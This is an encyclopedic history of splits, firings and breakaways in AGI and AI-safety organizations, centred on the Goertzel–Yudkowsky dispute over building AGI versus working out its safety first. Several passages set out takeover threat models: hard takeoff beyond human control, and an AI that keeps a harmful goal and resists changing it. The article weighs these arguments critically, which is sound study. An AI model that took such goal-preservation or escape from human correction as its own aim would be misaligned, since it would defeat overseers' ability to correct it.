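# Splits, expulsions and breakaway groups in AGI and AI safety organizations

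## The organizations, their funders and the ways they divided

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do, though organizations define it differently. AI safety is the effort to prevent such systems from causing great harm, including human extinction. Since about 2000, a small set of nonprofits, start-ups and, later, very large companies has tried to build AGI, make it safe, or both, and these groups have split repeatedly. Researchers have quit, a board has fired its chief executive, and some of the best-known AI companies exist because their founders fell out with an earlier employer. They disagreed about what to build first, who should control a laboratory, what to publish, whether to sell models, and whose money to take.

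### The organizations and who paid for them

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a 20-year-old self-taught writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who supplied its early money. (The "Singularity" is the point at which technology produces minds smarter than human ones.) It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in January 2013. Its budget was tiny for years. According to an independent chronology, Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel matched $100,000 of donations in the winter of 2005–06, and Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, joined Edwin Evans in matching up to $125,000 five years later.

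Companies were already trying to build AGI. The mathematician Ben Goertzel started Webmind in New York in 1997 to build and sell a thinking machine, and it closed on 2 April 2001. A week later, in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, Goertzel (2001) wrote that the money had come from a co-founder's family, readers of a *Wall Street Journal* column about the firm, a friend's loan, a small Chicago venture firm, and a retired UBS currency chief who became chief executive. Few of the investors understood the science. A partner at the venture firm told prospective investors that if the machine never worked, they could at least say they had been in on "a really interesting swindle." To earn money before the machine was finished, Webmind used parts of it to predict financial markets.

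In his CV, Goertzel put the total at roughly $21 million and also listed a $100,000 grant from Jeffrey Epstein's foundation that paid his salary in 2001. According to the business plan that Cognitive Bioscience (2001) circulated that June, his next start-up, which sold gene-data software, included about a dozen former Webmind staff. A separate company, Novamente, continued the AGI work.

Peter Voss's Adaptive A.I., formed in 2001, turned commercial after finishing its first AGI engine in 2008. Voss said in Futurism's *AGI Innovations secures $4 Million in Funding to develop AGI* that serving customers had "essentially halted" the research. In 2014 he formed another company to resume it.

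These people thought of themselves as a field. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang, 2007), an online introduction by a former Webmind researcher, traces the field to a 2006 book that Goertzel co-edited and a workshop that year for around 40 researchers.

DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in London in 2010, was far more successful. Legg had worked at Webmind, and in 2008 he had argued with Yudkowsky in the comments on one of Yudkowsky's essays. DeepMind's early investors included Tallinn, Elon Musk and Thiel's venture fund, and Google bought the company in 2014.

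OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, with Sam Altman and Musk as co-chairs and $1 billion in pledges from Musk, Thiel and others. But by its own later count, it received only a little over $90 million from other donors and under $45 million from Musk. In 2019 it created a "capped-profit" company, which limited investors' returns and left the nonprofit's board in control. That year Microsoft invested the first of several billion dollars.

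Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn led its first funding round, which raised $124 million. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire later convicted of fraud, led the next round, which raised $580 million. Amazon and Google later invested much larger amounts.

Most of these disputes were between people who knew each other, and the two sides often shared a donor. Thiel helped fund the Singularity Institute and DeepMind and pledged money to OpenAI, while Tallinn backed the Singularity Institute, DeepMind and Anthropic. The staff overlapped too. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, who evaluated charities at GiveWell, corresponded with Tallinn about whether the Singularity Institute deserved donations. Their first phone call included Dario Amodei, according to Timelines. Ten years later Amodei was running Anthropic. Karnofsky went on to lead Open Philanthropy (Coefficient Giving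 since 2025), the largest funder to come out of effective altruism, a movement that looks for where money and work do the most good. Open Philanthropy has made grants to both MIRI and OpenAI.

### How the Singularity Institute changed its purpose

According to MIRI's own account in a January 2024 strategy update, its founders wanted smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky then looked into this and decided he had been completely wrong, and "around 2003" the institute turned to what people now call alignment, which means giving an AI goals that are good for people. On its website, MIRI gives looser dates, 2000 to 2003.

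The documents from those years fit this only in part. Yudkowsky announced his founding plan to a mailing list on 1 January 2000, almost seven months before the institute existed. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) aimed to build a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person and repeatedly redesigns itself to become smarter, by 2010 and preferably by 2005. It called for supporters to fight or evade any government regulation of AI development, and Yudkowsky thought the project might have to move to Australia or China. But his reason for haste was a kind of safety argument. He didn't see AI as an extinction risk, but he expected weapons built with nanotechnology to be the most likely cause of human extinction, and wrote that "we need to outrace nanotechnology."

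Concern about the AI itself began well before 2003. *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky's April 2001 announcement, listed "Friendly AI" among the institute's subjects, defined it as "goal architectures for benevolence", and said the institute was starting to press the idea on other AI projects. It also said the institute's long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity" by building the seed AI. That June, Yudkowsky published version 1.0 of *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length treatment of the subject, with an endorsement from Goertzel, whose company had just failed. A month later the institute launched its own programming language, Flare, to help build the AI.

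By mid-2001 the institute planned both to work on safety and to build AI as soon as possible. It then began to put safety first. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, recalled looking back in late 2002 at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and realizing that, insofar as they were coherent enough to do anything, they would have killed him and everyone else. He wrote that he had accepted Friendly AI as a consideration without ever believing that failure was possible. He concluded that he had to stop and say "I'm not ready to write code." He wrote this account six years later to teach readers a lesson about rationality, so it should carry less weight than a document from 2002 would. It is consistent, though, with the next known event, the institute's cancellation of Flare in 2003.

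The institute's public language changed more slowly than its founder's views. A blog post from April 2004, *The Singularity Institute* (2004), reproduced a description of the institute as "devoted solely to creating the Singularity", though the blogger may have copied an old page. A month later, Emerson (2004) called it a nonprofit for "humane AI research" in *The SIAI Voice*, the new executive director's bulletin.

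The mission statements on its tax returns, which Timelines collects, show a longer drift:

- 2000–2006: to create "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence"
- from 2007: to develop "safe, stable and self-modifying" AGI, and to foster a research community around it
- from 2010: to develop "the theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI
- from 2013: to make sure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, and to build one only "as necessary"

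Over about thirteen years, the institute went from treating building AGI as its whole purpose to treating it as a last resort. In 2007, about midway through, it made Goertzel its director of research, and in 2008 it helped fund OpenCog, his open-source attempt to build an AGI. The 2003 date is therefore fair for Yudkowsky's change of mind but looks too early for the institute as a whole. MIRI has since moved further, and now wants all AI development stopped until someone solves alignment.

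### Splits, expulsions, spin-offs and breakaway groups

A split is the departure of several people, or of a leader, over a disagreement, whether or not a new organization follows. For example, Goertzel stepped down as the Singularity Institute's research director in 2010, after the institute had lost interest in OpenCog. An expulsion is the removal of a person against their will, by dismissal, a board vote or a ban from a forum, as when OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023. A spin-off is a new organization that forms out of an old one with its consent, such as the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which grew out of the Singularity Institute in 2012 to teach clear thinking. A breakaway group, such as Anthropic, is a new organization founded by people who left an old one over a disagreement.

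Some departures are hard to classify. Michael Vassar, the Singularity Institute's president, left in 2012 to found MetaMed, a medical advice company. The public record gives no disagreement behind his departure, so MetaMed may not have been a breakaway. Singularity University, founded in 2008, was never an offshoot of the Singularity Institute, despite the similar name and the futurist Ray Kurzweil's activity in both. *The Singularity Wars*, an insider's guide to these groups, opens with "The good news is that there were no Singularity Wars". The university bought the institute's annual conference in December 2012.

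The table lists the main events from 2010 to 2025. The reasons are those that people or organizations gave publicly around the time, and several are disputed.

| Year | Organization left | People | Stated reason | Organization founded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Singularity Institute | Ben Goertzel | Institute played down OpenCog | None; OpenCog continued |
| 2012 | Singularity Institute | Anna Salamon, Julia Galef and others | Rationality training needed its own home | CFAR (spin-off) |
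| 2018 | OpenAI | Elon Musk | Possible conflict with Tesla's AI work | xAI (2023) |
| 2020–21 | OpenAI | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and others | Different vision of safe AI research | Anthropic |
| 2021 | OpenAI | Paul Christiano | Wanted to do more theoretical alignment work | Alignment Research Center (ARC) |
| 2023 | OpenAI | Sam Altman, fired by the board | "Not consistently candid" with the board | None; he returned within days |
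| 2023 | ARC | Beth Barnes and the model-testing team | Testing had become a separate project | METR (spin-off) |
| 2024 | OpenAI | Leopold Aschenbrenner, fired | Company: a leak. He: a memo on poor security | An investment fund |
| 2024 | OpenAI | Ilya Sutskever | A personally meaningful project | Safe Superintelligence |
| 2024 | OpenAI | Jan Leike | Products had come before safety | None; he joined Anthropic |
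| 2024 | MIRI | Scott Garrabrant and the agent foundations (mathematical theory) team | MIRI's turn to policy | None; independent work |
| 2024 | OpenAI | Mira Murati | Time for her own exploration | Thinking Machines Lab (2025) |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil | Wanted to speed up the automation of work | Mechanize |

DeepMind doesn't appear because its long argument with Google over control ended without a mass departure.

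### How far to trust the record

Most information about these events comes from people with a stake in them, and the different kinds of evidence are unreliable for different reasons.

Forum archives are the best source for the early years. Mailing lists such as SL4, and later the website LessWrong, hold thousands of dated posts by people who did not know how things would turn out. But they hold only what people chose to post, and some of the old text has been changed. The surviving copy of Yudkowsky's plan is a revision from April 2001, with notes marking much of it obsolete. The SL4 copy of Emerson's 2004 bulletin gives the institute's web address as intelligence.org, a domain the institute adopted in 2013, so somebody must have altered the text.

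Tax returns are in some ways better sources, because an officer signs them under penalty of perjury and anyone can read them. *SIAI* (2011), by a LessWrong user with no ties to the Singularity Institute, used them to examine the institute's funding. They are more useful for tracing amounts than for establishing who was involved. Timelines reports that the institute lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, but one entry attributes the theft to a contractor and another to two former employees.

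Organizations' own statements show what their leaders wanted outsiders to believe, but they leave things out. MIRI does not mention Goertzel or OpenCog in either of its two accounts of its history, though Goertzel held the title of research director for about three years. MIRI was unusually frank in its 2024 update, where it printed a staff member's dissent from the new strategy in a footnote. OpenAI's board, by contrast, said almost nothing about why it had fired Altman.

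Lawsuits have revealed much more. Musk's case against OpenAI made public emails from 2015 to 2018 in which the founders argue about control and money. The founders weren't writing with a 2024 lawsuit in mind, so the emails are strong evidence of what they were telling each other. They are weaker evidence of the whole story, since each side picks the messages that help it. Witnesses under oath can be punished for lying, but they can still misremember or repeat hearsay. Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman, conceded in a deposition almost two years afterwards that he had relied on second-hand information.

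Much of the reporting about OpenAI depends on anonymous interviews. A good reporter checks one source against another, but readers can't see who the sources are, and people with a grievance have more reason to talk to reporters.

Confidentiality agreements are one reason the record of these splits is distorted. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticize the company or reveal the promise, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after Vox published them that month. Anthropic acknowledged that summer that some of its severance agreements had also barred criticism. Silence from someone who left either company in those years is therefore weak evidence that they left happy.

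The other is fame. Eight of the thirteen rows in the table concern OpenAI. It may have had the most disputes of these organizations, but it has also drawn the most reporters, lawsuits and books. Webmind employed more than 80 people, by Goertzel's count, but nearly everything on record about how it ended comes from him.

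## Build AGI first or work out its safety first

In the 2000s Ben Goertzel and Eliezer Yudkowsky both expected AGI fairly soon, thought it could end the human race, and wanted to prevent that. They disagreed about whether to start building AGI or work out its safety first. Goertzel thought people would learn how to make AGI beneficial by building early, limited systems in the open and studying them. Yudkowsky came to believe that building a self-improving AI without a worked-out theory of safe goals would probably be fatal. Despite this disagreement, both had titles at the Singularity Institute for about three years.

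### Webmind and where its people went

Goertzel formed his view while building AI. He designed the Webmind AI Engine as many small software agents that would recognize patterns in one another and create new agents, and he expected intelligence to emerge from their interactions. According to his essay on the company's failure, the team tried to get the program to learn language by finding patterns in text, which didn't work very well. They added databases of linguists' grammar rules, which helped only up to a point. Eventually they decided that they were building a baby, and that people would have to teach it by doing things with it in a simple simulated world of files and directories. It might then understand moving house by analogy with moving a file. Goertzel still argues that people should raise an AGI somewhat as they raise a child, and that it will pick up decent values that way.

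They never began teaching it. Version 0.5, which they completed at the start of 2001, ran hundreds of times too slowly for that and had hundreds of interacting settings to tune. The company had employed up to 130 people, 60 of them in Brazil. In its bankruptcy notice, Webmind blamed an overseas media firm for pulling out of a multimillion-dollar investment while arranging the wire transfer. Goertzel's essay also describes a later funding round that partly collapsed after a minor scandal about one of the investors. He thought the machine was three-quarters finished, and the company had scheduled human-level intelligence for mid-2002. That schedule was wrong by decades, and LessWrong commenters still cited it ten years later as a reason to distrust his intuitions about AGI.

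The staff scattered. The New Zealand office set out to rebuild the company's text-sorting software and sell it, and a small hedge fund kept using the market predictor. One programmer went home to Bulgaria to build a thinking machine alone in his apartment, which he expected to take three months. More than 30 of the Brazilians kept working without a company to pay them.

Goertzel founded Novamente the same year to build a new AGI design inspired by Webmind's, and contract work helped support it. According to the 2008 profile *Ben Goertzel*, Novamente had just over 20 people, and its past and current clients included the defence contractor Northrop Grumman and the US Centers for Disease Control. In *Goertzel vs Epstein*, Goertzel recalled that Jeffrey Epstein, whose foundation had given him a grant, asked deeper questions about his AGI work than most potential funders did.

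Shane Legg went into theory, and in 2006 he and Marcus Hutter published a formal definition of general intelligence. That year Legg also tried to prove mathematical limits on anyone's ability to guarantee that an AI will behave ethically. The attempt failed, according to the Singularity Institute's *Research Areas* (2011), a research plan that a blogger copied that April. In 2010 Legg co-founded DeepMind.

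In *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, Goertzel recalled that Yudkowsky visited Webmind's New York office in 2000 to persuade the staff to stop, or at least to think hard about safety. Yudkowsky also showed him Flare, the language he meant to build AGI with. Goertzel sees a contradiction between the plea and the plan, one that has lasted ever since. But he wrote this in 2025, and his dates are imprecise. He puts his own time at the Singularity Institute in the "early aughts", although he started there in 2007. The visit and the demonstration are easy to believe, but the plea to stop may belong to a later conversation, since Yudkowsky was still in a hurry to build AI in 2000.

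### Goertzel as director of research

In January 2005 Yudkowsky wrote, "If Novamente should ever cross the finish line, we all die," and added that otherwise he would already be working for Goertzel. Yet he contributed a chapter to the book on AGI that Goertzel edited around then, and in September 2007, according to Timelines, the institute made Goertzel its director of research.

The idea seems to have come from Tyler Emerson, the executive director. In July 2008 the institute and Novamente provided the first funding for OpenCog, which started from Novamente's code. Google's Summer of Code, which pays students to work on open-source software, funded 11 interns. Someone at the institute later said, rather wearily, that it had backed OpenCog because outsiders complained that it wrote no code, and had installed "Professor Ben Goertzel" because they complained that Yudkowsky had no academic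 credentials. By this account, neither step changed anything.

In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) played down his job at the institute. He took the title while the institute was helping to fund OpenCog, but wrote, "I never actually directed any research there apart from OpenCog." Other people directed the rest, and occasional talk of working in a more unified way came to nothing. He considered all this normal for a small organization.

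Outsiders had reason to think Goertzel did more, since Lifeboat Foundation's undated biography, *Dr. Ben Goertzel*, says he was responsible for "overseeing the direction of the Institute's research division". Another biography from the period, UMBC ebiquity's *Ben Goertzel*, lists the post alongside his jobs running Novamente and a bioinformatics company, so he can't have had much time for it. If the dates in Timelines are right, he also held the title for ten months before OpenCog existed.

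Both men seem to have influenced the research plan. It includes Yudkowsky's questions about whether a self-modifying AI would keep its goals, a theory of how to raise a "baby AGI" that cites Goertzel's work, and a proposal to test AGIs for ethical behaviour in a simulated world. The Singularity Institute promised that "AGI design and engineering will be our central focus in Phase II." The plan is unsigned, so Goertzel may not have written any of it, but his approach had a larger place in the institute's written plans than either man later suggested.

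Emerson left in early 2009 and Michael Vassar took over. Goertzel wrote in 2010 that the institute then decided OpenCog was outside its focus, and that "after a bit of delay" he gave up a title that no longer described anything he did. He stayed on as an adviser and said that was going great. In 2025 he put more weight on ideas. He said he and Yudkowsky had tried to reconcile their views, without much success, and had parted in friendly disagreement "on many fundamentals". The two accounts are compatible. The earlier one is closer to the events, but he was still an adviser when he wrote it and had reason to be polite.

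Yudkowsky was harsher. When someone on LessWrong called Goertzel a former researcher at the institute, Yudkowsky replied that this was disingenuous. He said Goertzel had never drawn a salary and was "a long-time opponent of these ideas", and that Emerson had only once wanted to fund one of Goertzel's projects. When a reader pointed out that Goertzel's title, director of research, might confuse people, Yudkowsky said he was willing to call it "a mistake on Tyler Emerson's part".

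The two men roughly agree on the facts, since neither claims that Goertzel ran the institute's research. But blaming Emerson doesn't explain why Goertzel kept the title after Emerson had left. Commenters were still calling him the research director under *Advice for AI makers* (Armstrong, 2010), a LessWrong post from that January. One of them, Wei Dai, asked how an institute that feared AGI could have a research director who was trying to build one. Yudkowsky replied that he and Goertzel were each convinced the other was "mostly harmless". Another commenter asked how much of this harmlessness came from Goertzel's thinking sensibly about the risk and how much from "perceived impotence". Yudkowsky answered, "Wholly perceived impotence." So he still thought, as he had in 2005, that a finished Novamente-style AGI would kill everyone, but he didn't expect Goertzel to finish one.

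### The "Scary Idea", premise by premise

Goertzel published his reply to the institute's view on 29 October 2010, after its supporters had filled the comments under a post about his project, OpenCog. Several hoped OpenCog would fail so that it wouldn't kill everybody, and one compared going ahead without complete certainty to committing the Holocaust. Goertzel gave the name "Scary Idea" to their belief that anyone who moves toward advanced AGI without a provably safe design, or something close to it, is highly likely to end the human race.

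He said he had never seen anyone set out the argument, so he assembled it from what people around the institute had told him and written:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values might rapidly turn into something with little or no respect for them.
3. Once an AGI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff" is fairly likely. It would improve itself again and again, becoming vastly more intelligent, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
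4. Unless the takeoff starts from a provably safe design, it is highly likely to produce an AGI that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

The point about random minds proves little by itself, because nobody proposes to build a mind at random. The fragility of human values is supposed to fill that gap. If getting the values almost right is as bad as getting them wrong, then aiming carefully at them without a proof isn't good enough. The hard takeoff removes any chance to notice the mistake and fix it. The last premise is nearly the conclusion already, and the conclusion also depends on the takeoff happening. Someone who gave the takeoff a 60% chance, and disaster a 60% chance if it came, would end up at 36%, which is a terrible risk but not "highly likely".

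There was a serious technical case for working on theory first. A self-improving AI rewrites its own code, and the Singularity Institute noted that existing decision theory offers little help with programs that do this. Giving the AI the goal of keeping its goals isn't enough, because it could still misjudge what a new version of itself will do. Nobody had stated precisely which goals to give it, either. Yudkowsky had informally proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", a top-level goal meant to represent the collective desires of a population. The research plan left open under what conditions a population would have such a volition, since people's beliefs might diverge too much. If a takeoff left no time for corrections, someone would have to answer these questions beforehand.

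Goertzel found the premise about random minds reasonably plausible, though he wondered whether great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with the rest of the universe. He rejected the claim that human values are fragile, arguing that they have changed throughout history, already take many forms, and will keep changing along with AGI. This argument only weakly supports his optimism, because those past changes all happened in human brains, and the worry is about what happens to human values in something other than a human brain.

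He accepted that a takeoff could happen but saw no way to put confident odds on it. He thought it very unlikely until an AGI had clearly shown the intelligence of a highly intelligent person, and he expected the path to that level to be fairly gradual. He had no strong sense of how likely a takeoff from a friendly-looking but unproven AGI was to turn out badly. He thought this would depend on features of the system that researchers would discover by experimenting with early AGIs.

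He also doubted that anyone could ever supply the proof. A proof about a computer depends on assumptions about physics, which physicists sometimes revise. It also needs a mathematically exact goal, but people understand "safe" and "friendly" mostly through experience and empathy, which they can't write down as a formula. He suspected that any highly intelligent system running on a realistic amount of computing power would be unpredictable in some basic way. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computing power to build. He still thought it was closer to a provably friendly AI than anything the institute had made public.

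He wanted to build artificial toddlers, video game characters, robot butlers and assistants for scientists, and to study their ethics as well as their thinking. Researchers would develop a theory from the results. Humanity could then decide whether to go on to superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to keep watch over dangerous technology. He thought delay was also harmful, because people were dying of diseases that AGI could help cure and other dangerous technologies were advancing. His slogan was "You don't have to kill my grandma to avoid the Holocaust!", though he immediately partly retracted it.

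The choice between the two programmes depends mostly on the premise about takeoff. Goertzel's plan requires weak systems to stay weak long enough for people to study them. If they do, he gets evidence that theory alone couldn't provide. If an early system can take off without obvious warning, the experiment meant to show whether AGI is safe could kill everyone. Neither side had data on this in 2010.

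### What the institute's side replied

The fullest reply came from Luke Muehlhauser, who had become the institute's executive director in November 2011. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) records messages he and Goertzel exchanged from January to March 2012. They discussed at length how to reason. Muehlhauser treated probability theory as the ideal that good thinking approximates. Goertzel answered that the theorems behind this assume computing power no real mind has. He also said he strongly suspected that precognition and other psychic phenomena exist, which hurt his standing with LessWrong readers.

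When they got to AGI, Muehlhauser asked whether a machine far more capable than people, whose goal was to reshape every molecule into an image of Mickey Mouse, would ever choose a different goal. He thought not, citing Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper on the drives that advanced AIs would tend to have. The reasoning is that the machine would judge the change by the goal it already had, and giving up that goal would mean fewer Mickey Mouses. On this view, intelligence makes a machine better at pursuing a bad goal without improving the goal.

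Goertzel doubted that such a machine could exist. Pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so he expected any real intelligence to run partly on processes without explicit goals. Such a system might change its goals as it interacted with the world, and he thought it would drift away from stupid ones. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this, but said the institute had none for its side either, even though its staff, unlike him, were paid to write and philosophize full-time.

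He also described a 2010 class at Rutgers University where Anna Salamon of the institute was a guest lecturer. By his account, Salamon told the students that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of friendliness was "almost sure" to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she gave the argument about random minds. He replied that nobody was proposing to build a random mind, and that people like him wanted to start from a friendly-looking goal system and a roughly human-like design, then bring the AGI up with care. She said that the risk was at least above zero and that with stakes this high it was better to be safe than sorry. He said he'd had much the same argument with Yudkowsky, Vassar, Emerson and others over the years.

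This is Goertzel's paraphrase, and Muehlhauser accepted it only on condition that Goertzel was remembering correctly. If he was, the retreat matters, because a small chance of extinction may well justify great caution but doesn't support telling a researcher that his success would almost certainly kill everyone. It also leaves out the premise about fragile values, which could have answered Goertzel because it applies to an AGI that somebody has carefully tried to make friendly.

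Goertzel asked the institute to drop the Scary Idea, argue for it rigorously, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser, who headed the institute, more or less agreed to the last two. He said publicly that the view was common there and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least to his satisfaction. He also said he would work through the arguments and write up the case for whatever he ended up believing. Goertzel thanked him for the concession, though Muehlhauser didn't say he thought the idea was false.

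In the meantime he offered a paper he had written with Salamon, in which they made the milder claims that an uncontrolled "intelligence explosion" could destroy everything people value and that a controlled one would bring enormous benefits. Goertzel thought these claims were so hedged that they were almost obvious.

Some LessWrong readers couldn't see what was missing from the argument. One of them argued in the comments under the dialogue that a hard takeoff makes an AI immensely powerful and that its goals become fixed along the way. The commenter added that an AI wouldn't arrive at human values by itself, and that if its goals leave out even one value that matters to people, the results will be horrible. This is tighter than the version about random minds because it also covers designers who mean well. But it still assumes a hard takeoff and fragile human values, the premises Goertzel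 had rejected. Another commenter thought people on LessWrong were imagining a program built from learning algorithms and decision theory, while Goertzel was imagining something roughly half program and half person.

### OpenCog's successors and the case for openness

In 2012 Goertzel described the OpenCog design as "maybe 50% implemented". It has never produced an AGI. By autumn 2025 he was building a successor, Hyperon, with teams at SingularityNET and TrueAGI. By then, large language models (LLMs), the systems behind modern chatbots, had overtaken everything that came out of Webmind's line of work. LLMs drew little on that work or on the institute's mathematics, which had also failed to produce a safe design. Goertzel thinks LLMs lack the right internal structure, so he doesn't expect scaling them up to lead to AGI. He expects some combination of technologies to get there around 2029, and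 says he is designing Hyperon for self-understanding, reflection and moral agency.

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Goertzel replied with much the same argument he had made in 2010. By 1 October, Clark (2025) had recommended the reply in *Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong*, a post to a mailing list descended from the 1990s futurist forums where he had known both men. Goertzel thinks the book still jumps from "AGI might kill everyone" to "AGI will". A reader objected under Goertzel's essay that the book makes a narrower claim, about superhuman AI built with anything like current techniques. The correction is fair, and it makes the dispute a little odd, because Goertzel isn't using those techniques.

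As further evidence about values, he points out that mammals are more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles, and that people can feel for a wider range of creatures than most other mammals can. He also takes the fact that training can shape how LLMs behave as a hint that machines can learn values. The comparison with animals is weak, since mammals evolved to care for their young and no AI has that history. The point about LLMs is stronger because it concerns actual machines, though he says it holds only "to a limited extent".

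He now puts much more weight on who controls AGI. He argues that an AGI is less likely to end up with the narrow goals of one company or army if thousands or millions of people contribute to it and help govern it. Open-source software is often safer than closed software, and he thinks the reasons are similar. Two projects he is involved in, SingularityNET and the ASI Alliance, are meant to provide decentralized platforms for running AI. He fears that warnings like Yudkowsky's will drive development underground or lead to regulations that give control to a small elite.

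This fits poorly with what he wrote in 2010, when he was "a lot more worried about nasty humans taking early-stage AGIs" than about hard takeoffs, because nasty humans can use an open system too. He answered in 2025 that narrow, self-centred organizations developing AGI behind closed doors are far more dangerous than the general public developing it in the open. He may be right, but the analogy with open-source software doesn't show that he is. Developers can usually release a fix when outsiders find a flaw in ordinary software, but they can't take back a capable AI from people who already have a copy and want to do harm with it.

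## Bans and breakaways around the Singularity Institute and LessWrong

Ben Goertzel held a title at the Singularity Institute despite disagreeing with Eliezer Yudkowsky for years, but other critics had a harder time. Yudkowsky controlled the SL4 mailing list and founded LessWrong, the group blog where many of the institute's supporters later gathered, so he could end arguments he was taking part in.

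There is a good case for giving somebody that power. Readers have limited time, and one persistent poster who gets the research wrong can take up a lot of it. Some ideas may also be dangerous to publish, and a moderator who waits for proof may act too late, because people will already have read the post. If an idea is of no use to readers, they lose little when a moderator deletes it, even if it wasn't dangerous.

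The argument against deletion is that it also removes the evidence other people would need to judge the moderator. Outsiders can't tell whether a ban protects readers or shields a leader from criticism. This matters more in a group that thinks it is preventing human extinction, because its mistakes could do great harm and its members can use that goal to excuse silencing anyone who points them out.

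### Richard Loosemore and the conjunction fallacy

Richard Loosemore, who had published on AI and cognitive science, thought the institute was planning the wrong kind of machine. Its staff mostly imagined an AI that pursues a utility function, a formula that scores possible outcomes. Loosemore thought this design might be too unstable to produce even human-level intelligence, and that a different kind of motivation might be extremely stable and therefore safe. A LessWrong reader later pointed out that a stable machine could still be dangerous. Loosemore also argued in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (2006) that systems made of many simple interacting parts sometimes evolve chaotically.

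Loosemore was already quarrelling with other SL4 members in October 2005. In *Re: Loosemore's Proposal* (Wilson, 2005), another member argued that an AGI whose behaviour people could formally verify would look more like ordinary software than like an organism. Loosemore replied that his opponents were unknowingly taking the "logic" approach he was criticizing.

The argument that ended with his ban was about psychology. In spring 2006 Yudkowsky posted part of a draft chapter on the mistakes people make when they judge global risks. It described an experiment in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told students about Linda, a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice. Of 142 students, 85% thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the first description can't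 be more probable than the second. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

In *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy*, Loosemore (2006) replied that the students were probably answering a different question. In normal conversation, someone who hears "a feminist bank teller" and then "a bank teller" will take the second to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, and on that reading the students made no mistake.

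Loosemore saw that this couldn't explain another experiment in the chapter. One group of students rated the chance of a North American flood that drowned more than 1,000 people, and another group rated the chance of a California earthquake that caused such a flood. The second group gave higher probabilities, although neither group had seen the other's question. Loosemore suggested that it never occurred to the first group that an earthquake could cause a flood, but he offered this only as a possibility that somebody would have to test. He may well be right, but the students' answers were still in error, because the first question covered floods from any cause. He was less modest about the implications, and asked whether AGI researchers who equated good thinking with calculating probabilities would "blind themselves" to evidence that human minds do something better.

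Yudkowsky told Loosemore that the misreading theory was very old, that experiments had refuted it many times, and that he should read the literature. They were still arguing in August, by which time Loosemore had tried a related problem on himself. In it, people bet on one of three sequences of red and green die rolls. The shortest sequence is contained in one of the longer ones, so it must be at least as likely to turn up. Loosemore rushed, looked at the proportions of red and green, and chose the longer one. He thought this showed a sensible mental process. On 25 August, Yudkowsky (2006) replied in *Re: The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy* that this was the standard result, and that the standard explanation was that people judge how typical something looks instead of how probable it is. He said Loosemore could not have missed this if he had read much of the research.

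Yudkowsky had the better of this exchange, but he overreached when he said Loosemore had no idea the field existed. Loosemore had listed researchers he considered sympathetic, and Yudkowsky stopped after looking up two of them and finding nothing relevant. The list also included Barbara Mellers, who had worked on exactly this question. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) examined Ralph Hertwig's claim that the effect disappears when experimenters ask about frequencies instead of probabilities. The two sides agreed on tests in advance and ran them with the help of an arbiter. So at least part of the subject had been in serious dispute five years earlier. Yudkowsky later made his general point more patiently, in a passage Collins (2019) reproduced in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*. He granted that people may question experiments,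 but complained that they often dismiss an unwelcome result by supposing the subjects misunderstood the instructions.

On 26 August Loosemore reposted his arguments to the list in at least nine parts. Yudkowsky banned him that month. Loosemore said he had just offered to submit the dispute to an outside expert, nominated by anyone, and to accept that expert's opinion. He said Yudkowsky then expelled him, using quotations taken out of context, and soon afterwards forbade further discussion of the subject. Yudkowsky said Loosemore had presented himself as a seasoned expert on human thinking, fully familiar with the research on this fallacy, "which was obviously false".

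They reargued all this in 2012, in the comments on Holden Karnofsky's critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Loosemore, by then teaching at Wells College, called the institute "a cult-like community in which dissent is ruthlessly suppressed". Other commenters asked why such a critical post had so many upvotes, and Loosemore said it was because the institute wanted the money Karnofsky controlled. That doesn't explain the votes of LessWrong readers who didn't work for the institute, some of whom opposed donating to it. Luke Muehlhauser said Yudkowsky had recommended him for executive director while the two were disagreeing at length about several fundamental issues.

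Loosemore also damaged his own case by making an inaccurate complaint. That April he had written on Facebook that LessWrong had thrown all his comments in the trash within a day. Muehlhauser explained that readers had voted them down, and that the site hides comments with a score below −3 until someone clicks on them. Loosemore replied that a crowd that shouts someone down is censoring them too. Muehlhauser called the complaint "misleading to the point of being dishonest" and compared it with the messages that had got Loosemore banned. Loosemore denied that he had been dishonest on either occasion.

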